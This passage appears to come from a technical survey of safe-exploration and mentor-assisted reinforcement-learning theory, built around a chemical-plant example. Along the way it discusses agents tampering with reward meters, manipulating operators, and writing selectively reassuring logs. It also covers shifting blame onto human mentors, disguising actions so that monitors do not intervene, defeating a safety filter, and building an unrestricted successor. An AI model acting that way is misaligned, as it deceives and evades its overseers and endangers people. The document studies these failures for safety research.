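Cohen also questioned a line in the 2017 proof. Kosoy assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state, and notes that this loses no generality because she can discard the unreachable ones. Cohen commented that discarding them might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other.

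The assumption is weaker than that. Kosoy discards only states that the agent could never have visited. A destroyed plant stays in the model because a working plant can become a destroyed one, even though nobody can reverse the damage. Cohen still has a point in a looser sense. As long as the mentor is sane and the agent takes only actions the mentor might take, neither ever makes an irreversible mistake. The agent can then learn by trial and error much as it would in an environment without traps, and most of the proof relies on this.

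The environment must also have a finite number of states, which is a more serious restriction. Kosoy later constructed an example showing that without this restriction, a sane mentor isn't enough. In a plant version of the example, the agent adds ingredient a or ingredient b in each round until it decides to stop. The plant then runs for as many rounds as the mixing took. In one possible world, the reward is proportional to the share of a in the mix, and in another, to the share of b. The mentor chooses each ingredient by tossing a coin but knows when to stop. Each wrong choice loses only about one round's reward, so the mentor is sane by any reasonable extension of the definition.

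But the mentor behaves identically in both worlds, and the agent sees no reward until it has stopped and can no longer change the mixture. The agent therefore cannot guarantee more than half of the achievable reward, as in Heaven or Hell. Its choices together fixed the outcome permanently, even though no single choice was a big mistake. This example cannot occur in an environment with finitely many states, because they cannot represent an unlimited count of the ingredients.

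### When the reward and the mentor become unreliable

An agent that learns from a visible reward may find ways to change what it sees. At the plant, it could recalibrate the output meter so that every batch looks excellent, or manipulate the operator. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the reward signal and the mentor are no longer reliable there.

Her inverse setting already allowed for corruption, but only if the mentor behaves as if the agent would do the worst possible thing forever once corruption occurs. She thought this assumption was much too strong, because by then the agent might have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the mentor.

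For sane mentors, Kosoy uses a simpler method. In each hypothesis, she replaces all the corrupt states with one inescapable state with zero reward, then runs the same kind of algorithm as before. The agent now avoids the meter for the same reason it avoids the valve. As the horizon grows, the share of value it loses still shrinks at the same rate.

In return, the theorem needs more conditions. As long as the state is uncorrupted, the mentor must be sane and must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. There must also be a nearly best action that is certain to avoid corruption, so the theorem doesn't cover a plant where every good plan carries a small risk of corruption. Any two hypotheses that imply nothing has been corrupted so far must agree about the reward.

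MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announced Kosoy's paper, describes this result as ensuring, under certain assumptions, that nobody tampers with the agent's reward or advice and that the agent's own advisor cannot lead it into a corrupt state. The part about the advisor is one of the assumptions, because the definition excludes any advisor who might corrupt the agent. Kosoy's paper leaves out corruption for lack of space.

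Kosoy described the requirement as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". She also acknowledged that real corruption is a matter of degree. An operator who reads slightly flattering reports every day for a year may end up approving almost anything, and no single report marks the point where the operator became unreliable.

### Why a latent catastrophe turns "sane" into "optimal"

So far, disasters have happened only because somebody did something wrong. Suppose instead that the plant's pressure-relief system has failed, and that the plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding every hour until somebody repairs it. The best repair takes 10 hours, so the plant has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the repair. A competent but slower repair takes 20 hours, which lowers the chance to 98 per cent.

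The slower repair permanently loses about 1 per cent of the plant's long-term value. By definition, a sane mentor never takes an action that lowers long-term value, so the mentor has to choose the best repair and carry out every step without delay. The mentor must therefore act optimally, at least until the danger is over, even though the definition seemed to require only avoiding disaster.

This defeats Kosoy's purpose. She wanted guarantees for AI systems that can handle catastrophes people can't, such as a dangerous AI system built by somebody else. If the theorem applies only when the mentor already responds perfectly to the emergency, it gives no guarantee in the cases where people most need help.

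Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017), where DRL stands for delegative reinforcement learning, divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In safe states, the mentor still has to be sane. In dangerous states, the catastrophe may strike with probability δ per round whatever anyone does, and the mentor may do anything at all with probability δ. Kosoy judges the rest of the mentor's behaviour as if these chances did not exist. A slow repair then causes no lasting loss, so a slow mentor counts as sane again. At each step, the mentor must still have a probability greater than ε of doing what a good plan for ending the danger requires.

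If that plan takes τ rounds on average, the agent's loss is at most about

δ × τ^(1/4) × t^(3/4),

provided that catastrophes come much sooner than the horizon and that the plan takes much less time than the horizon. Roughly, τ^(1/4) × t^(3/4) limits how many extra rounds the agent spends in danger while it learns, and each of those rounds carries a risk of δ.

In Kosoy's example, averting the catastrophe requires entering a secret code of n binary digits. Each keystroke types a 0, types a 1 or erases the last digit, and carries a small risk δ of catastrophe. Once all n digits are entered, typing another 0 or 1 confirms the code. Confirming the right code ends the danger for good, and confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The mentor types and erases at random. When the code is complete, the mentor confirms it with probability ε if it is right and δ if it is wrong, and otherwise erases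 a digit.

If n = 100, δ is one in ten billion and the horizon is a trillion rounds, the mentor alone needs about 2^100, or 10^30, keystrokes to find the code, so the catastrophe is practically certain. If we ignore constants, the theorem limits the agent's loss to about 32 per cent, and this limit shrinks towards zero as n grows and δ and the horizon change to match.

A simple strategy does far better than the bound. Suppose the agent has ten candidate codes and ε is 0.1. It types in a candidate, delegates to the mentor, retypes the digit each time the mentor erases it, and moves on to the next candidate after 44 refusals. The chance that the mentor rejects the right code 44 times in a row is about 1 per cent. Trying all ten candidates takes fewer than 3,000 keystrokes, with a total risk below one in a million.

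The mentor in this example can sometimes recognise a good plan but can't find one. Kosoy compares the agent with Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent, which does whatever its overseer would approve of. But the agent begins with a great advantage, because the theorem keeps the number of hypotheses fixed while n grows. If it had to consider all 2^100 codes, its search would be as hopeless as the mentor's. The theorem therefore shows how a weak mentor can be enough for an agent that already has a short list of possible answers, but it leaves open where the list comes from.

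The mentor also still has to avoid big mistakes once the danger is over, which the plant operator doesn't. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic, because the agent only has to find some arrangement of the world that the mentor would endorse and that leaves no impending catastrophe the mentor can't prevent. At the plant, this might mean replacing the bottom valve with one that nobody can open under pressure. An interlock that an operator can bypass, like the one at Illiopolis, would not be enough.

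### Staying sane while an AI system is at work

In every version with a sane mentor, the conditions apply even to states that only an AI system would bring about. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, asked Kosoy why anyone should expect such a mentor to exist. She argued that, to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best one, the mentor would have to understand a lot about how the AI system makes decisions, including its model of the world.

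Kosoy took this to be partly a problem of handing over control. People act on intentions and reasoning as well as on what they can see, so an operator who is sane when working alone may not be sane when taking over halfway through somebody else's plan. Even if an AI system behaved exactly like the operator, the operator couldn't see its reasons and so couldn't just carry on from where it stopped. For example, an operator who takes over after the system has washed out one of several identical reactors might not know which one is safe to drain.

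She suggested that the mentor keep a "diary", a written record of their reasoning that forms part of the environment. The agent models the mentor's behavior, including what the mentor writes, so it would keep the diary too. The operator could then read the diary before taking over. The agent's designers might also have it assume that writing in the diary has no side effects on the rest of the world.

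Taylor replied that this dealt with only part of her objection, because the AI system also changes the world in ways the mentor may not understand. If the system is building a nuclear reactor and the mentor doesn't know how reactors work, there is little reason to expect the mentor to make sane decisions. The system could first write its plan in the diary, but she thought this amounted to requiring the system to be transparent, which is itself a hard problem.

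Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought her version had an advantage, because it doesn't need a separate technique to build in transparency. She argued that a sensible mentor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of it, so an agent that takes only actions the mentor might take wouldn't either. Another researcher worried that the mentor might fail to notice that a complicated gadget was a self-replicating robot. Kosoy similarly answered that the mentor would not build a complicated device they didn't understand, so the agent wouldn't either.

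This is a good answer if the mentor refuses whatever they don't understand. But people often approve things they only think they understand, and then the agent may do the same. The diary doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's explanation has to be one the mentor could have written, and people can write explanations that are convincing and wrong. Kosoy conceded that the agent could record every argument the mentor might have thought of for a plan and none of the arguments against it. She hoped to strengthen the scheme with ideas from debate. Without such an addition, the agent could fill the plant's log with true, reassuring entries and leave out that the reactor was still under pressure.

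## Guarantees measured against the mentor

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy, but only if its mentor never makes a big mistake, which rules out the plant operator. Other researchers assume nothing about how good the mentor is and prove only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor does. This relative guarantee still holds if the operator turns out to have a 5 per cent chance of destroying the plant instead of 1 per cent. But it then allows the agent a risk of about 5 per cent too.

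The value of such a guarantee depends on where the comparison starts. The guarantee may require the agent to do as well as the mentor would have done from the beginning, or only as well as the mentor would do from the agent's current situation.

### Mentee

In their paper on the dangers of thorough exploration, Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. They avoid calling the mentor an expert because their results don't require the mentor to be near-optimal.

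Mentee starts with hypotheses about the mentor's policy and about its environment, including every environment a computer could simulate. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took control for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it does whatever has the highest expected reward according to its beliefs.

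Mentee begins with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers shrinks to zero. By the time this probability is near zero, Mentee can accurately predict the results of following its own plan and of letting the mentor take over. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would change its behaviour, so in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

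Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever, and the same chance of holding a dispenser that usually gave one point. The mentor used the traps' locations to avoid them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three thorough explorers, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

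This mentor never makes a big mistake, but the plant operator could make one whenever Mentee deferred. The risk would be smaller if Mentee deferred rarely. If Mentee made a million decisions and deferred on 7 per cent of them, an operator who opens the valve on average once in a million decisions would destroy the plant with a probability of about 7 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the operator made every decision.

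Nothing protects the plant in the same way from Mentee's own mistakes. Both theorems describe behavior in the limit and compare the two policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent can satisfy them even after it has destroyed the plant. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that a false belief could still lead the agent to destroy itself while pursuing reward.

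They also considered having a supervisor veto dangerous actions, which interferes less with an agent that is doing well. They think this is better if the supervisor can recognise danger. But in complex environments, they expect that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. An operator might never stumble on a combination of 30 valve settings that ruptures a pipe, yet see nothing wrong with it when a system proposes it.

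In another paper from 2020, Cohen and Hutter tried to make the agent's own choices safer by having it plan for pessimistic models of the world and ask a mentor for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes this agent as an attempt to contain the most severe risks without first defining what people want. The agent's performance eventually rivals that of a single mentor, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The safety bound also weakens as the environment becomes more complex.

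### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that covers the whole period in which the agent is learning. In their model, the payoff μ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of survival is therefore the product of its payoffs:

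μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, with both calculated for the same sequence of situations. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to shrink to zero as the number of steps T grows. The usual aim of shrinking average regret to zero would be far too weak. An agent with a 1/√T chance of catastrophe at each step meets that aim, because the chance per step approaches zero as T grows. But over 10,000 steps, this agent has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each step and almost no chance of surviving them all.

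The agent never sees its payoffs, since in real life people see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking the mentor what to do. To avoid asking every time, it has to transfer what it learns to similar situations, so Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If the agent is in situation x and takes the action that the mentor would take in situation x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in x by at most

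c × (the distance between x and x′),

for some constant c. For example, if the mentor has approved a setting at 60 degrees, the same setting should be almost as safe at 61.

The assumption is plausible for temperatures, but whether it holds depends on how engineers describe the situation. If they describe mainly the reactors' positions and dimensions, the two reactors that the operator at Illiopolis confused have descriptions that are close together, but the right action at one is fatal at the other. Local generalisation then holds only if c is enormous. Including the pressure would move the two descriptions far apart.

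Even with this assumption, no agent can guarantee safety in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent must choose between two actions. The range has 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decided which action is safe in each, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action's chance of causing a catastrophe rises gradually from zero at the edges of a section to one in 20,000 in the middle. If the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. About 450,000 of its decisions are wrong, with an average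 risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000, even though no single decision carries a risk above one in 20,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. Plaut and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how freely the policies in a class can combine different choices in different situations. In the example, the class allows every possible combination of coin tosses. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, or the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in one place, an agent can learn the mentor's policy with a standard method called Hedge. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor's answer.

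Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, but one mistake could still be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore have the agent check, before it takes an action, how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If the distance is too great, the agent asks for help. This limits the harm each mistake can do, and with the right threshold, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink to zero.

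Regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrink slowly if describing a situation takes many measurements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n measurements and T steps, regret is about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and one measurement, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten measurements, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. It would take 10^42 steps for the share to fall to 10 per cent. A chemical plant has far more than ten measurements, although a good description might need only a few of them.

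Suppose each of the operator's decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the plant. Over a million decisions, the operator has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding this, and with one measurement the agent's chance is at most about one percentage point lower. Over ten million decisions, the operator's chance falls to 0.005 per cent. This is less than the permitted regret of about 0.5 per cent, so the agent could be certain to destroy the plant and still satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

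Although the theorem assumes nothing about the mentor's quality, local generalisation restricts the kinds of mistakes the mentor can make. Suppose the operator almost always leaves the valve shut but opens it in one situation that is only 0.001 away from an ordinary one. If the payoff there is 1 for leaving it shut and 0 for opening it, c must be at least 1,000, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to c. The model also assumes that the mentor always acts the same way in the same situation, so it poorly describes an operator who slips at random.

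Local generalisation describes systematic errors much better. An operator who always mishandles restarts can satisfy it with a moderate c, as long as restarts look quite different from normal operation. The agent will then learn to mishandle restarts too, which adds nothing to its regret.

### Separate paths from the same start

Because both products use the same situations, this measure misses the harm an agent does by getting into situations that are dangerous for anybody, where the mentor's chance of survival is low too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) uses a stricter comparison. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate paths, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's.

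Suppose the plant earns a point per decision for 10,000 decisions, and the agent opens the fatal valve at decision 100. If we compare the two policies only in the situations the agent reaches, the agent loses one point relative to the operator, because the operator would also earn nothing after the explosion. If we instead let each policy run the plant separately, the operator's plant keeps running, and the agent loses about 9,900 points.

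Plaut and colleagues bound this regret by splitting it into the loss from acting differently from the mentor in the situations the agent reaches and the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have.

The bound on the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor follows from the earlier result about catastrophes. The algorithm never observes its payoffs, so that result holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that measure the chance of moving to a good state. An agent with little regret under all these functions must reach nearly the same distribution of states as the mentor. A difference at one step can affect all later steps, so the regret in total reward can be up to T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. The average regret per step still shrinks to zero because the catastrophe regret does.

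With n measurements, the total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers only finitely many states.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, however, this one cannot try to surpass a mediocre mentor. It ignores its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so if the operator always uses a temperature that wastes half the output, the agent will too. It is also limited by the mistakes of an operator who destroys the plant once in a million decisions. Over a million decisions, that operator earns about 632,000 points on average. With one measurement, and ignoring constant factors, the theorem allows the agent to earn about 32,000 fewer. Over 100 million decisions, the operator still earns only about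 a million points, because the plant rarely lasts much longer than a million decisions. The permitted regret is also a million, so the theorem guarantees nothing over that period.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to obtain. Everything relevant must also be observable, and the class of policies must be specified in advance. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. At the plant, the operator's logs would provide this data for ordinary situations.

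### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen use the same setting as Mentee, in which the environment can be anything a computer could simulate and the agent pursues reward itself. Their agent may have several mentors. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow for rewards as low as −L, where the designers choose a large L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

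For example, suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step and thinks of a scheme that would raise this to 1 forever, but with probability p would lower it to −L forever. It will prefer the scheme only if p is below 0.1/(L + 1). If L is 1,000, that threshold is about one in 10,000. If the agent thought that 0 was the worst possible reward, it would accept any risk below 10 per cent.

Before each step, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect under its beliefs. If that value is −1 or less, it hands the step to a mentor. Otherwise it usually takes the action with the highest expected value. It calculates these values as if it would never hand over control, so it has no direct incentive to prevent handovers.

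A cautious agent might also miss good strategies that its mentors know. At step t, it therefore has a t^(−1/3) chance of handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for about ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. If γ is 0.99, each of these periods lasts about 230 steps around step one million, and mentors are in charge about 70 per cent of the time. Around step one trillion, mentors are in charge about 4 per cent of the time.

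The regret theorem shows that the sum of the squared amounts by which the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's grows no faster than about T^(2/3) ln T over T steps. The agent therefore trails the best mentor by more than any given amount in a shrinking fraction of steps. This improves on Mentee, whose theorem gives no rate. But the constants are so large that, with L at 1,000, γ at 0.99, one mentor, and an initial belief of one in a million in the true environment, the bound rules out nothing until T exceeds 10^23. Ebtekar and Cohen also compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's own history, so this theorem, like Mentee's, does not count the lasting effects of earlier mistakes against the agent.

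A separate theorem deals with those mistakes. Let E be an event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history, such as an open bottom valve on a pressurised reactor. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, then the agent never triggers E while it is pursuing reward unless a mentor has already done so.

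The proof relies on the agent having a hypothesis for every disaster that a program can describe. Under one of these hypotheses, the world behaves normally until E first happens, and every later reward is −L. Until E happens, this hypothesis fits everything the agent has seen, so the agent always gives it a probability of at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, even this small probability reduces the agent's expected value after E to −1 or less. The agent can foresee this, so it either chooses another action or finds that all its options are equally bad and hands over to a mentor.

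The designers don't have to list the disasters in advance, because one value of L covers all events up to a given complexity.

### The cost of a large imagined loss

Each additional bit of complexity doubles the L that the designers need, and a larger L makes the agent hand over control more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of handovers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

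where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true environment. The agent hands over only when it sees a chance of at least about 1/L of a negative reward within its horizon. Each time no such reward arrives, it becomes more confident in the truth, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

If L is 1,000, γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−20) (about one in a million), the limit is about 1.4 million steps. The table shows what happens as the event becomes more complex.

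| K(E) + C, in bits | Smallest sufficient L | Limit on safety handovers | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 million | 16 days |
| 20 | 1 million | 1.5 billion | 46 years |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 48 million years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^25 years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, hardly enough to describe an open valve on a pressurised reactor. A w of 2^(−20) is also optimistic, since it corresponds to describing the whole plant in 20 bits. But these are upper limits, and the agent might hand over control far less often. Ebtekar and Cohen say only experiments can show whether designers can find a useful balance between performance and safety.

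With the plant operator as mentor, handovers are dangerous. If the agent used all 1.4 million handovers, an operator who opens the valve once in a million decisions would have a 75 per cent chance of destroying the plant. Handovers for exploration add to this risk, because the operator would control at least 70 per cent of the first million steps, which alone gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In both cases the safety theorem remains true, because a mentor opened the valve first.

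The theorem also offers less protection once a mentor has triggered an event. With the smallest sufficient L, a single occurrence ends the guarantee. If L is a thousand times larger, the guarantee lasts until the event has happened 36 times. This limit hardly matters for an explosion that destroys the plant, but it matters for warning signs, such as the earlier interlock bypass at Illiopolis. If an agent with the smallest sufficient L had been learning at that plant, the guarantee would no longer have protected against the agent bypassing an interlock itself.

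Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if the mentors are short computer programs, E can be "an action that no mentor would ever take", and the agent will then never take such an action. This doesn't help much with a human mentor, because people aren't short programs, and this E excludes any action that a person has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking.

The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has, if a simple program can recognise that result. More adventurous mentors would help, but only if someone could establish that they were safe even when taking over a situation the agent had created. The agent might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, because its beliefs cover every possible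 program.

### Abstaining instead of asking

All these agents need a mentor to ask, which may be impractical when many systems are in use. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

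The existing policy is good in one completely familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If the reward starts at 1 and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, committing is certainly worthwhile within a distance of 1. Further away it may not be, and at a distance of 1,000 it could lose up to 999.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. An agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance is infinite, as it can be when extremely unfamiliar situations are not rare enough. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem, however, begin by trying every action at least once.

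But caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. An agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 points in the good world, and one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad world. This is Heaven or Hell again, and adding abstention as a cautious third option doesn't help.

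When situations come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink to zero. The agent always abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it, because it can then tolerate larger losses while it learns.

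In one respect, this guarantee is stronger than the relative ones, because Liaw and Plaut compare the agent with the better of committing and abstaining in each round. If the existing policy imitates the plant operator and always mishandles restarts, the agent can learn to abstain from restarts, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agents would copy the mistake.

But to learn this, the agent has to see restarts go wrong, so the losses must be ones it can survive. The smoothness assumption ensures this inside the trusted region, because the reward there can't suddenly fall to a catastrophic level. The fatal valve breaks that assumption in the same way it breaks local generalisation. If the imitation opens the valve only once in a million decisions, the agent will probably see only good results until then.

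Abstaining must also be safe. That is a reasonable assumption for a system that recommends treatments to a doctor, who can decide without it. But a reactor may overheat mid-batch if nobody controls the cooling, so doing nothing for an hour could be as dangerous as opening the wrong valve. The engineers would need a shutdown procedure that works from every state the agent might reach, and somebody would have to design it and judge it safe.

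## How harm comes to be charged to the human

Suppose an agent abstains, the operator starts the shutdown procedure, and the plant explodes because the agent had left the reactor in a state that the procedure's designers never considered. An investigator could truthfully report that the operator ran the wrong procedure. Here, blame-shifting means attributing a harm to the human policy even though the system helped cause it. This can happen unintentionally, through the wording of a theorem, the choice of when to start counting losses, or a decision to treat the human's beliefs as correct.

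### A disaster that the mentor completes

Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem guarantees that their agent, while it pursues reward, never triggers a sufficiently simple event until a mentor has done so. The theorem does not rule out the agent making it likely that a mentor will trigger the event.

Suppose the plant has two identical reactors. For years, the operator has washed out and drained only reactor 1, and has opened the wrong reactor's valve about once in a million drains. The agent discovers that alternating between the reactors raises output by 2 per cent. It then hands over control for one of its periods of exploration. Reactor 2 now needs draining half the time, but the operator is used to walking to reactor 1 and opens the wrong valve once in 200 drains. Over 1,000 drains, the chance of an explosion rises from 0.1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The theorem remains true because a mentor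 opened the valve first in every explosion.

The agent has no reason to avoid this outcome. It plans as if it would never hand over control, so it doesn't consider how well an operator could manage the plant in the condition the agent leaves it.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their safety guarantees depend on the mentors never causing a bad event, and write that researchers must study how feasible this is when each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. One advantage of their design over having a human block dangerous actions is that a mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every catastrophic one. This is fairly easy for somebody who has run the plant all day, but somebody who takes over halfway through the agent's plan may not know any safe action.

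The theorem offers some protection against setups like this one, because "draining reactor 2" is itself a simple event. If no mentor has ever done it, a sufficiently cautious agent will not be the first. But a real operator has probably drained both reactors at some point, perhaps for maintenance, and a single occurrence can end the protection. The new schedule is dangerous because the operator expects a different reactor to need draining, and no short program can determine what the operator expects from the plant's instruments.

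### Regret that starts today

A guarantee that compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation leaves out any damage the agent has already done. Plaut and colleagues say that most earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors are of this kind.

By this measure, an agent that has done damage can even appear to outperform its mentor. Suppose the operator would earn 1 point per decision with the plant's original controls. The agent permanently alters them, wasting half the output and leaving controls that nobody else understands. It now earns 0.5 points per decision, while the operator would earn only 0.3 with the new controls. If we start counting after the change, the agent beats the operator by 0.2 points per decision. If we start from the day the agent arrived and let the operator run a separate plant, as Plaut and colleagues do, the operator still earns 1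 point per decision after the change, and the agent trails by 0.5.

Ebtekar and Cohen's regret theorem also starts from the current situation, so the agent's regret here is zero. Regret is the theorists' measure and not the agent's goal, so the agent gains nothing by making the controls confusing. But if it made them confusing for some other reason, the theorem would still hold and the damage would not show up in the regret.

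### Optimal by the mentor's beliefs

A theorist can also judge the agent by what the mentor believes. Kosoy's conditions on a mentor still make sense if "safe" means safe in the world as the mentor understands it. The theorist can then try to show that the agent does as well as possible by the mentor's expectations. This is attractive because the mentor couldn't expect any other agent to do better. But the agent also inherits the gaps in the mentor's knowledge.

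Suppose an operator is as confident in the interlock as Borden Chemical's analysts were, and thinks a shortcut has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an explosion. The true chance is one in 1,000. The shortcut gains 0.1 units and an explosion loses 10,000 units. By the operator's beliefs, the expected loss is 0.001 units and the shortcut is clearly worthwhile, but the true expected loss is 10 units.

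An agent that acts optimally on these beliefs takes the shortcut whenever it can, and has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the plant within 1,000 uses. The operator may have held the same beliefs for years and taken the shortcut only five times, for a total risk of 0.5 per cent. People seldom act on their beliefs as consistently as an optimal agent would, so a false belief can do much more harm once such an agent adopts it.

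Whether it is fair to blame the operator depends on what the agent knew. If neither had evidence against the operator's belief, they were equally ignorant. But if the agent's data included reports of operators bypassing interlocks at a similar plant, the operator's ignorance no longer explains why the agent took the shortcut. A guarantee that refers only to the operator's beliefs treats these cases alike.

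### Which mistake was decisive

To prevent a second accident, engineers have to decide which action to forbid. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) proposes a shared database of catastrophic mistakes. Each entry records an action and the situation in which it was catastrophic, and no agent may repeat that action in that situation. In tests on a toy problem, agents with such a database took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than agents trained with several existing methods. However, the experiment assumed that the agents learned immediately which of their actions had been the mistake.

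Shperberg and colleagues explain why this is a strong assumption. In their example, an agent moves along a row of states towards an unsafe one, and both available actions lead forward at every step. The mistake was the action that took the agent into the row, because after that it could not avoid the harm, even though the last step looks like the mistake. When outcomes depend on chance, the mistake is even harder to find, because an action may cause harm only occasionally.

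There are two suggested ways to find the action that made an accident unavoidable. If engineers have a simulator, they can work backwards from the accident to that action. If accidents are rare, experts can investigate each one, as they already do in aviation.

At the plant with two reactors, engineers working backwards from the explosion would arrive at the operator. Under the agent's schedule, the operator still goes to the right reactor 199 times in 200, so the explosion becomes unavoidable only when the operator opens the valve. A search for the point of no return tends to end with the last person who could have prevented the accident. The engineers would then forbid opening a bottom valve on a pressurised reactor, which everybody already knew was fatal, and leave the schedule in place.

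An investigator who asks only what caused this particular explosion will find the operator's slip, but not the schedule that made such slips 5,000 times as frequent. Shperberg and colleagues say that an investigation should ideally identify a whole family of mistakes, which requires asking something closer to why the slips became so frequent.

### How agents learn from being overruled

A learning algorithm also has to assign credit and blame. When the operator overrides the agent, the plant carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt) proves that common algorithms handle this mismatch differently, which affects whether the agent learns to avoid the operator.

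Suppose the agent can make a batch on either of two production lines, only one of which the operator monitors. A batch on the unmonitored line earns 8 points. On the monitored line, a batch made as normal earns 10 points, but the operator halts half of these batches, and a halted batch earns nothing. The agent can also disguise what it is doing on the monitored line, in which case the operator never intervenes but the batch earns only 9 points.

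Q-learning, a standard method, values a situation by the best available action, whether or not the operator would allow it. It therefore values the monitored line at 10, chooses that line and continues as normal. It earns 5 points on average and never learns to avoid the operator.

Another standard method, Sarsa, values a situation by the actions that the plant carries out there. This gives the monitored line a value of only 5, so the agent moves to the unmonitored one. It doesn't use the disguise, because Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the action the agent is choosing now. Langlois and Everitt show that a variant of Sarsa that uses the agent's intended next action ignores overrides, as Q-learning does.

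Some methods, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most. These methods would find the disguise, which earns 9. Langlois and Everitt cite a similar case, an experiment by Saunders and others in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions.

Q-learning therefore looks like the best choice for engineers who want to be able to interrupt an agent. But Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores every change to its actions will also fail to avoid damage to its own machinery, since such damage also changes its actions.

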